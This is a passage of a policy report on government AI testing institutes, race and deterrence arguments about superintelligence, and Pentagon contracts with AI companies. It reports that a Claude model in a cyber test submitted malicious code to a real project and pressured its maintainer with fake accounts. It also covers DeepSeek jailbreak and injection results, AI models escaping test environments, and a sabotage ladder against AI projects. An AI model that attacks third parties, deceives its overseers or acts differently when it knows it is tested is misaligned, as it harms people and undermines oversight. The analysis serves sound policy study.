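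The agency supplied the secrets and clearly influenced the questions, but Anthropic acted on the answers by changing its product. The agency already knows how to make warheads, so learning what Claude knows about them would hardly help anyone fight a nuclear war.

Cyber tests are different because, if a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software, the finding is as valuable to an agency that wants to break into that software as to whoever defends it. Information about what models can do may then pass from the testers to people who conduct offensive operations, even if the testers had only defense in mind.

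### Two evaluations and what became of them

In July 2025 the White House told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate advanced Chinese models. Two months later the centre responded by publishing a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models did worse on most of them, and the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

In the security tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

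CAISI published all this, so anyone could act on it, including DeepSeek, companies choosing a model, and officials deciding what the government should buy. Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The following June, Senator Budd, a Republican, cited the evaluation in a letter about CAISI and sent copies to several senior officials, including the director of the NSA (Budd, 2026).

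Marcus Raskin would have recognized the circumstances of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. The government wanted to show that American models were better than Chinese ones, and it asked CAISI, which it funds, to compare them. CAISI found that the American models were better. The results could still be right, and other researchers could check them by repeating the tests, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Outside researchers couldn't do this with RAND's secret studies. The government's request influenced which models CAISI examined, but it need not have influenced the results as much.

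In July 2026, the British institute ran a cyber test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later reported that no harm had resulted.

In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which its researchers replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when they told it that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

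The institute could change how it runs tests, and Anthropic could change how it trains models, without a commander's decision. The institute also published an account of how one of its own tests had reached a third party's software. A body that mainly served secret customers would have found it easier to keep quiet about this.

### The classified framework of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities and worked out how to exploit them. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on such models. The order required officials to create classified benchmarks for cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a system would count as a "covered frontier model".

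The law firm Alston & Bird writes that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian agency that protects American networks) develop the benchmarks in consultation with the director of NIST and others. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as covered, after consulting several officials, including representatives of the Department of War. According to Defense One (2026), the commerce secretary also helps develop the benchmarks.

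Trump's AI order lets developers of covered models give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The American Bazaar notes that the order creates no licence or compulsory approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considered its institutional machinery substantial, and Austin and Barsky (2026) saw the order as a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach.

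The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework but would not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House also would not say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished.

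By then AI models had escaped from test environments, and officials were discussing confidential safety measures with the companies. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, and that technology companies were offering ideas partly to keep their federal contracts. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public benchmark of hacking ability would give attackers a list of useful skills, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to the framework as a whole, which sets out what companies and the government have agreed to do.

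In late September, company leaders signed a separate voluntary self-regulation framework at the White House (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but as of early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the results.

Civilian agencies had meanwhile lost influence. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported that public discussion of the president's new AI task force had left out CISA, and that experts warned the group might struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without it. Three weeks later, in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that Clayton, who already had intelligence and AI duties, would also run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent director.

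### Inspectors by law

Some members of Congress want to replace voluntary testing with legal duties. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. According to Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require frontier companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules.

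In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described the discussion draft, which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. No such bill had become law by early December.

Companies now invite assessors in, but under this law an evaluator stationed at OpenAI could stay even if the company objected. The evaluator would work for a federal regulator with real power over AI companies, so the draft would give AI safety researchers a government job but not a military client. That could change if the evaluators also had to report what they learned to the NSA.

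### Whether a security focus narrows safety

Governments have good reasons to concentrate on security. They know things about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that no university or company can lawfully find out, so government testers add most in these areas. The security label has probably also protected the work. The American institute survived a change of president under a new name, when one devoted to "safety" alone might well have closed.

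Security and alignment also overlap more than the argument about names suggests. Claude Mythos 5 caused a cyber incident when it attacked a real software project, which nobody had asked it to do. An institute that studied only human attackers would have missed the risk from the model's own behavior.

The strongest argument against the new focus is that a remit limited to "demonstrable risks", the American phrase, may delay work on the hardest question. Testers can show that a model helps with hacking, but nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape human control, which people who worry about it consider the gravest risk. A security focus doesn't have to cause this delay, since the British institute kept loss of control in view and pays for alignment research. The British decision to drop bias matters a great deal to people who suffer from biased systems, but bias is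 not among the severe harms covered by "AI safety research" as this report uses the term.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the British renaming for a different reason. It took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, and warned that such systems carry serious risks because they are vulnerable to attack. AI Now was inferring a good deal, since the partnership's announced purpose was to assess risks. If frontier models are too unreliable for military use, someone competent should test them and tell the ministry. An institute that did this would reduce the danger AI Now describes, but it would also acquire a military client.

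### Civilian testers or a channel to operations

The British institute appears to be a civilian testing body. A science ministry funds it, and ministers set its remit, but its researchers choose much of their own work within that remit. It depends on companies for access to unreleased models and on security agencies for some of its knowledge of threats. It publishes a fair amount. GCHQ and the defence laboratory could both use its findings, but neither appears to decide what it studies.

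Until 2026 the American centre was in a similar position, though it had closer ties to the military through TRAINS. The June order strengthened those ties. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, decides which models deserve early government access. The director has usually also commanded US Cyber Command, which fights in computer networks and could use a capable hacking model. If staff at the centre help build the benchmarks the director relies on, they are doing part of their work for a military agency that sets the question and controls the classified information.

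Evidence that operations depended on the answers would complete the comparison with RAND. The order assigns the NSA director a decision about classifying a model, which is not an operation, and the measures around it are mostly defensive. Austin and Barsky list stronger federal cyber defenses and a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity. But the government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds, and it would certainly classify any operation that drew on them. The lack of public evidence is therefore weaker evidence here than it is for the British institute, which publishes much more.

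Researchers at the centre have more to fear from political appointees than from generals. The American government fired one director of the centre within days, and it can also withhold its funding.

The military might also stop needing the centre. In the 1960s the Air Force grew tired of RAND and built up its own systems analysis. The NSA has far more money and staff than the centre, a $10 million office with an acting director, and it already has the authority to decide which models count. If the NSA does most of the testing itself, the United States will have military AI evaluators, but they will have little to do with the researchers who joined a safety institute in 2023.

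## Arguments that treat artificial general intelligence as a national-security matter, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on AI policy, read Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of RAND and found it uncomfortably familiar. The analysts' long hours, blunt arguments and sense of secret insight reminded him of people who worked on AI risk, some of whom had also told him they weren't bothering with pensions. In *Are you really in a race?* he warned that they might also repeat the analysts' mistake. RAND had spent years preparing for a missile gap that did not exist, and the AI risk community might one day join a race against an opponent that wasn't competing.

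His other example was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard and other physicists pressed for it because they believed Germany was building a bomb. Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942, but the American one continued. Joseph Rotblat, who learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why.

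Belfield imagined an "AGI gap", in which researchers would come to believe that a rival had a real chance, say more than 10 percent, of building AGI first, and would campaign for a crash programme. A programme that took 0.4 percent of the economy, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would cost about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. If China wasn't racing, the project would mainly speed up a technology that nobody knew how to make safe. He advised researchers to check that the race was real, to be careful when people demanded secrecy, and to remember that a crash programme needs scientists, who can refuse to join.

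One reader accused Belfield of hindsight, since physicists in 1939 had good reason to fear a Nazi bomb. Belfield agreed, but he was struck that neither American build-up stopped when the truth came out. Another reader complained that both main cases supported Belfield's view, and that he barely discussed cases where people had underestimated a rival. (American officials once expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb.) Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to show how common such mistakes are. The warning holds up on that modest reading, and it also applies to people who have no military client.

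### The case for a government project

Two years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made much the argument that Belfield had feared. His *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A few more leaps as large as those of 2023 will bring AGI, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will follow soon afterwards.
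2. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons.
3. An authoritarian state that gets it first could make its rule permanent.
4. The United States must therefore get there first, and by a comfortable margin.

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would end up "at the helm" and that the leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He was forecasting what officials would do once they were frightened, but the essays also recommend staying ahead. Aschenbrenner thought a large lead would make AI safer, because the United States could "cash in" part of it by pausing to work on alignment. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

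Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out how much has to go right for the United States to win the race and use its lead to make AI safer. China must not attack while it is falling behind, and must then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without inflicting more damage than the United States can bear. The American government must also want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because a government that has raced for years in the belief that slowing down is dangerous will find it hard to change course.

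The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations on November 19, 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the commission defined as systems that match or beat people in every kind of thinking. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to help prioritize the project. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that the racing view was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which is a different aim from being first to superintelligence.

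*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study by the firm Gladstone AI, concluded that a national superintelligence project would be hard to set up and secure, and that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every frontier company.

Whether China is racing remains in dispute. Rendall and his co-authors find that China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd if it were in a desperate race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese sprint "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Marcus Raskin made a similar complaint about missile makers in 1963. Public behaviour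 is weak evidence about a secret programme, as Ellsberg's colleagues would have said in 1959, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than intentions. If China isn't racing now, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends looking at AI through "a national security lens", but it rejects the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company. They name Herman Kahn as a model for thinking about the unthinkable.

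Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Because both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, they have a strong reason to wreck the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this won't attempt it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

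"Superintelligence Strategy" describes sabotage of a rival's AI project as a ladder. At the lowest step, spies read the developers' messages. Hackers or bribed insiders then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the model turns out disappointing and its makers may never learn why. The next step is open cyberattacks on the cooling systems and power supply of data centres, followed by missile strikes on the buildings and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Burying a data centre wouldn't help much, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. It would also take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars.

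They think this standoff already exists and that governments only have to recognise it and keep it stable. They advise the powers to make clear in advance what each rung of the escalation ladder means, to put large data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also advise states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that nobody has to use missiles.

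They therefore object to the commission's plan. A desert compound full of AI chips would be visible from space and easy to hit, and China would not wait for it to succeed. They think a voluntary moratorium would also fail, because it would take effect when models became able to do dangerous things that armed forces want, such as hacking, and nobody could check that the other side had stopped.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

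Cold War deterrence rested on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, the deterring state has to strike before an AI project has hurt anyone, based on a guess about what the project will become. This looks like a step backwards for crisis stability, because the scheme only works if a state gains by striking first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have a precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers limited their missile defenses so that each remained exposed to the other. But they left mainly their cities exposed and kept protecting the weapons they would retaliate with. Albert Wohlstetter had spent years explaining why exposed bombers invite attack, and a data centre that is training a superintelligence is more like those bombers than like a city.

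Under MAIM, a state must also know when to strike. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and current measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Belief in a missile gap that didn't exist led the United States to build more missiles, but a mistaken belief in an AGI gap could lead a state to attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would start a war over an activity that looked harmless, or that cyberattacks alone would be enough. They think a government might risk war, however, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

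The political scientist James Fearon disputes a premise that Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner share, that AGI could free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. In a collection of papers that RAND published in September 2025, he argues that a disarming first strike would have to work perfectly without a realistic rehearsal, against an enemy who can use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect systems from networks. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, and there is much less reason to race or to sabotage rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists ways he might be wrong, including sensors that make the ocean transparent and reveal submarines, and an effective missile shield. Nobody can settle this yet. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, thinks the truth may matter less than what leaders believe, since fear of a disarming strike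 could provoke a war even if such a strike is impossible.

CISAC proposes comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, damage spreads through the climate and food supply in ways that are hard to predict. If AI similarly causes harm through many linked disruptions, there may be no single project whose destruction would prevent it.

### RAND takes up AGI

Fearon's and Mueller's papers belong to a collection that RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative commissioned jointly with Perry World House, a centre for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors asked how competition over AGI might affect international security. They let each author define AGI and "race", and published the papers with light editing.

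Analysts disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because each side has to guess how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the problem because it makes companies and governments cut corners. RAND staff have also written about the risks of preventive attack, modelled the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and published a critique of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

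Besides Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, the initiative's donors include Founders Pledge and Longview, which also raise money for work on catastrophic risks. Donors who supported alignment research when federal agencies ignored it now fund AI risk analysts at RAND, which the Air Force created. Some people now belong to both RAND and the AI safety community, which complicates any comparison that treats the two as separate.

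It doesn't give those people a military client. RAND and its university partner chose the subject of the 2025 papers, which are public, and the initiative's listed funders include no armed service. However, the gifts are only part of the budget, and much of RAND's income comes from government, including a continuing research programme for the Air Force. The funding note also covers only this initiative, so it wouldn't show whether an analyst who writes openly about AGI also works on classified studies for the Pentagon.

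### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument the assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence, which are that it will bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

If a rival understands the implications of an American project to build superintelligence, it will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack. The United States could avoid this danger if the rival hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but that is hardly possible at such a scale. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race is close and the United States no longer has the comfortable lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work. Spying makes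 the problem worse, because China would erase the American lead if it could steal the research and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't.

The same assumptions make losing control of superintelligence more likely. It could overwhelm every other military only if it improved very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it were controlled, the few people in charge could use it to overwhelm the rest of their country, so a race meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

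Advocates of racing often reply that even if all this is true, nobody can stop, because each side will cheat. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too. In their numerical example, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still make restraint the better choice.

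The example depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. Someone who thinks that winning alone is the best result would give it a number above 10, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Aschenbrenner's essays suggest that he would. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational government builds superintelligence anyway, because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it does and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. Their argument is most persuasive to a reader who already takes war and loss of control seriously. But it does show that someone who stresses how powerful superintelligence would be can't consistently treat the dangers of racing as minor.

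Katzke and Futerman are also more hopeful about inspection than some of the specialists they rely on. They borrow a framework from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who had found that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need the largest data centres. Vaynman and Volpe, writing for RAND the next year, put AI in an arms control "dead zone". They proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems.

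Security arguments can also be made against racing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) uses the Cold War to argue for détente. The superpowers came close to catastrophe in the Cuban missile crisis, and later limited their arsenals and banned some nuclear tests. Ferguson wants the United States and China to move quickly to arms control for AI. Presenting AI mainly as a matter of military power and rivalry between states therefore doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy, but it does tend to make the government's security officials the people who have to be persuaded.

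### Lower standards for military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think this way of talking has already done harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they compare today's AI companies with Cold War nuclear engineers. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Safety engineers still use similar figures. The strictest of four common grades allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

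AI has no agreed limits of this kind. Khlaaf and West say that companies and AI safety organisations have substituted looser ideas of their own. A safety case, for instance, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have used the term for claims that a model will not cause, for example, a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. Talk of an arms race and of human extinction then makes delay seem more dangerous than a faulty product, and armed forces adopt models that would fail ordinary military tests. Khlaaf and West's most serious example is Israel's use of general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. Errors in transcription or translation can pass into other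 software that recommends targets.

Their criticism of the testing is strong. A model that does well on general puzzles may still mistranslate a phone call, and a commander needs to know how often that happens. They have less evidence that warnings about extinction caused the lower standards. They quote Vice President JD Vance saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", which suggests that safety researchers had not persuaded him. They also treat the arms-race and extinction arguments as supporting each other, but Katzke and Futerman use the danger of losing control as a reason not to race.

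*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers the charge of vagueness. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI near that figure, and fear that competition will push them to accept a chance above 10 percent. Compton's limit is admirably strict, but nobody knows how to measure such a small risk for a superintelligence, and having one physicist choose the number is the opposite of what Starr had in mind. *Superintelligence Strategy* also says that adopting AI weapons is increasingly essential to military strength, while calling for meaningful human control over them. Khlaaf and West would want to see test results before the weapons are adopted.

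### Readers, posts and contracts

By 2026, top American politicians commonly described AI as a race. Donald Trump declared in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has cited the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate. Companies were making the same case, so it would be hard to show that any one essay caused this. But an argument can change what officials worry about, and make them see delay as helping an enemy, even if no one commissioned it.

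Published ideas can also reach war plans. Henry Kissinger set out his theory of limited nuclear war in a 1957 book. Ferguson writes that academic theorists never accepted it, but that it became part of NATO's plans for defending Europe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's sabotage ladder could also enter military plans, since it lists targets and methods that a military cyber unit could use. If a unit did use them, the three would have influenced an operation, and some of the moral criticism aimed at RAND's strategists would apply to them. But the unit would not be their client, because it hadn't asked for the study.

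Some people behind these arguments had closer ties to government, though mostly from before they wrote. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. Michael Horowitz, an editor of RAND's collection, had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Gladstone AI had already written a report on AI risk that the State Department commissioned, which made the department a client, though not a military one. Jacob Helberg sat on the commission that called for a Manhattan Project while advising the chief executive of Palantir, a supplier of military software. He later became an under secretary of state, but he had not come from AI safety research.

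Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund. RAND and a university commissioned the 2025 papers by Fearon and Brundage. Security clearances are harder to trace because the people who hold them seldom advertise it, but none of these publications depended on secret material that a government had supplied for the purpose.

Wang and the RAND staff worked for organisations that sold services to the armed forces. The Pentagon went to Wang's company, Scale AI, for data and software, but it goes to RAND for strategy. An officer who liked a published paper on AGI could therefore most easily commission another from RAND.

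## Military contracts with AI companies, 2024 and 2025

By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon was buying advice on AI strategy from frontier AI companies as well as from RAND. Two years earlier this would have been difficult, because OpenAI banned military use of its models and Google had promised in 2018 not to work on weapons. Between January 2024 and February 2025 both companies dropped these restrictions, and Anthropic made exceptions for government agencies.

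### How the companies changed their rules

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policy without announcing the change. The new version still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people but dropped the general military ban, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that it also wanted to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA. According to Army Technology, the company had been unsure whether its old rules allowed this work to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on.

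Defensive software is a good example, but OpenAI could have exempted it and kept the rest of the ban. Felix would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the study of Pentagon grant calls, thought the change left room to support military operations as long as the work didn't involve developing weapons "narrowly defined". She considered that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes the people and computers directing it. Even under the old ban, American service members seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork, and Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was reselling OpenAI's tools.

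Anthropic kept its general rules and wrote exceptions to them. In the summer of 2024 it announced, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. They could, for example, look for sabotage campaigns, human trafficking or signs that a foreign military was about to act. Anthropic allowed the last of these on the grounds that early warning leaves time for diplomacy. The agencies still could not use Claude to design or use weapons, spread disinformation, censor people or carry out malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's safety scale, which ranks models by how dangerous their abilities are. A safety researcher who gave a new model a higher rating could therefore have affected which models an intelligence agency could use, without dealing with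 the agency.

That November, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir's software. The agencies could use it with information classified up to secret, one level below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. An Anthropic executive said in the same report that the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified work, and that Claude would help officials analyse large amounts of data and make decisions. By February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Because officers used Claude through Palantir, Anthropic's staff had fewer chances to learn what those officers wanted to know.

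Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* allows the company to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a compliance analysis by ConductAtlas, points out that the public cannot find out which exceptions the company has granted.

In December 2024 OpenAI moved closer to combat by agreeing to work with Anduril, a defense contractor, on protection against drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, in order to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". The press release, which appears in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), said the purpose was to protect American and allied personnel from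 attack, and also mentioned threats from crewed aircraft.

Stopping a drone before it kills someone is among the most defensible kinds of military work. But OpenAI still had a rule against developing weapons, and software that responds to aircraft in real time is hard to separate from the system that brings them down. Suchman had pointed out this problem in January.

Google faced an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It then let its contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons, certain kinds of surveillance or technology that undermines human rights, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). On February 4, 2025, Google replaced these promises with a general commitment to proceed where benefits substantially outweigh risks. The new principles no longer ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally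 accepted norms" (Fortune, 2025).

In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons for dropping its weapons pledge. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was a global competition to lead it. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". In the same post, Google announced new measures against AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google could evidently drop the pledge and add to its alignment work on the same day because an aligned system follows its users' intentions, and those users may be soldiers.

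Google's reasons were closest to the racing arguments that Aschenbrenner and others had made the year before. OpenAI's were more practical, and Anthropic's concerned particular uses of intelligence, though Anthropic also wrote later about keeping democracies ahead. All three companies also stood to earn money from a customer that spends nearly a trillion dollars a year. None of them mentioned this motive in their published explanations.

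### What the Pentagon bought

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced that Anthropic, Google and xAI had received awards with the same ceiling. The office promotes the use of AI across the department and commands no forces. It made all four awards as "other transaction agreements", contracts that are exempt from the ordinary federal procurement rules and common in military AI.

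In announcing the work, OpenAI (2025) wrote about improving health care for service members and their families, simplifying the use of acquisition data, and cyber defense, while the official notices referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains". A CDAO official told Breaking Defense (*'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*) that the office wanted prototypes of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks partly on their own. An OpenAI official told the same publication that the company's rules still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons.

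More detail emerged in 2026, after The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, it reported that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses included logistics, intelligence, warfighting and automated decisions. The prototypes later became the basis for AI tools on the department's classified networks.

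Under the agreements, the companies could also receive test data for military uses of AI, the department's plans for adopting AI, and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". In return, they would comment on the department's AI strategy, brief it on how well their models performed, and predict how the technology would develop. Google would also inform the department about adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques" and run seminars on responsible AI. Some of the briefings would be classified.

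The secrets RAND worked with mostly belonged to the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission. In the AI contracts, each side has secrets the other needs, because the Pentagon knows its missions and the companies know their unreleased models. A company therefore has more bargaining power than an analyst who can't work without the customer's files. But a company that learns about military missions to improve its products also starts to see its research problems partly as the customer does. The Pentagon wanted this to happen, and hoped for "iterative refinement" of the models in areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

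Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also to take part in tabletop exercises, in which people play through an imagined crisis. RAND's team did something similar in the 1950s when it worked through a limited nuclear war in Iran. The Pentagon could use such exercises to teach officers how a model might fail or to plan operations, and the published description is too general to show which it intended.

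A contract amendment of February 27, 2026 extended OpenAI's work to classified networks and placed its staff closer to operations. OpenAI would send engineers to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers could work in "warfighting support settings" including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyberspace. The 2025 agreement did not include this wording. The arrangement resembles that of the RAND employees who worked beside Air Force units in Japan, Korea and Europe, though getting software running is a different job from recommending where to put bombers.

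The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. OpenAI had publicly promised that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be in the loop, and this section might describe what they do, or it might equally concern something else. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on those two companies' classified work.

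Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told The Intercept that the companies and their staff were "far more closely integrated" into military AI development than people had understood. The two-way briefings support this claim. She also thought that agreements to build "autonomous systems" cast doubt on the companies' stated limits on autonomous weapons. This inference is less certain because an autonomous system could be a supply vehicle or a program that sorts reports, and the redactions hide what the companies were building.

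AI companies continued to advise the Pentagon in 2026. OpenAI wrote that it would join a working group the Pentagon was planning, made up of leaders from AI companies and cloud providers and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff.

### Forecasts of risk

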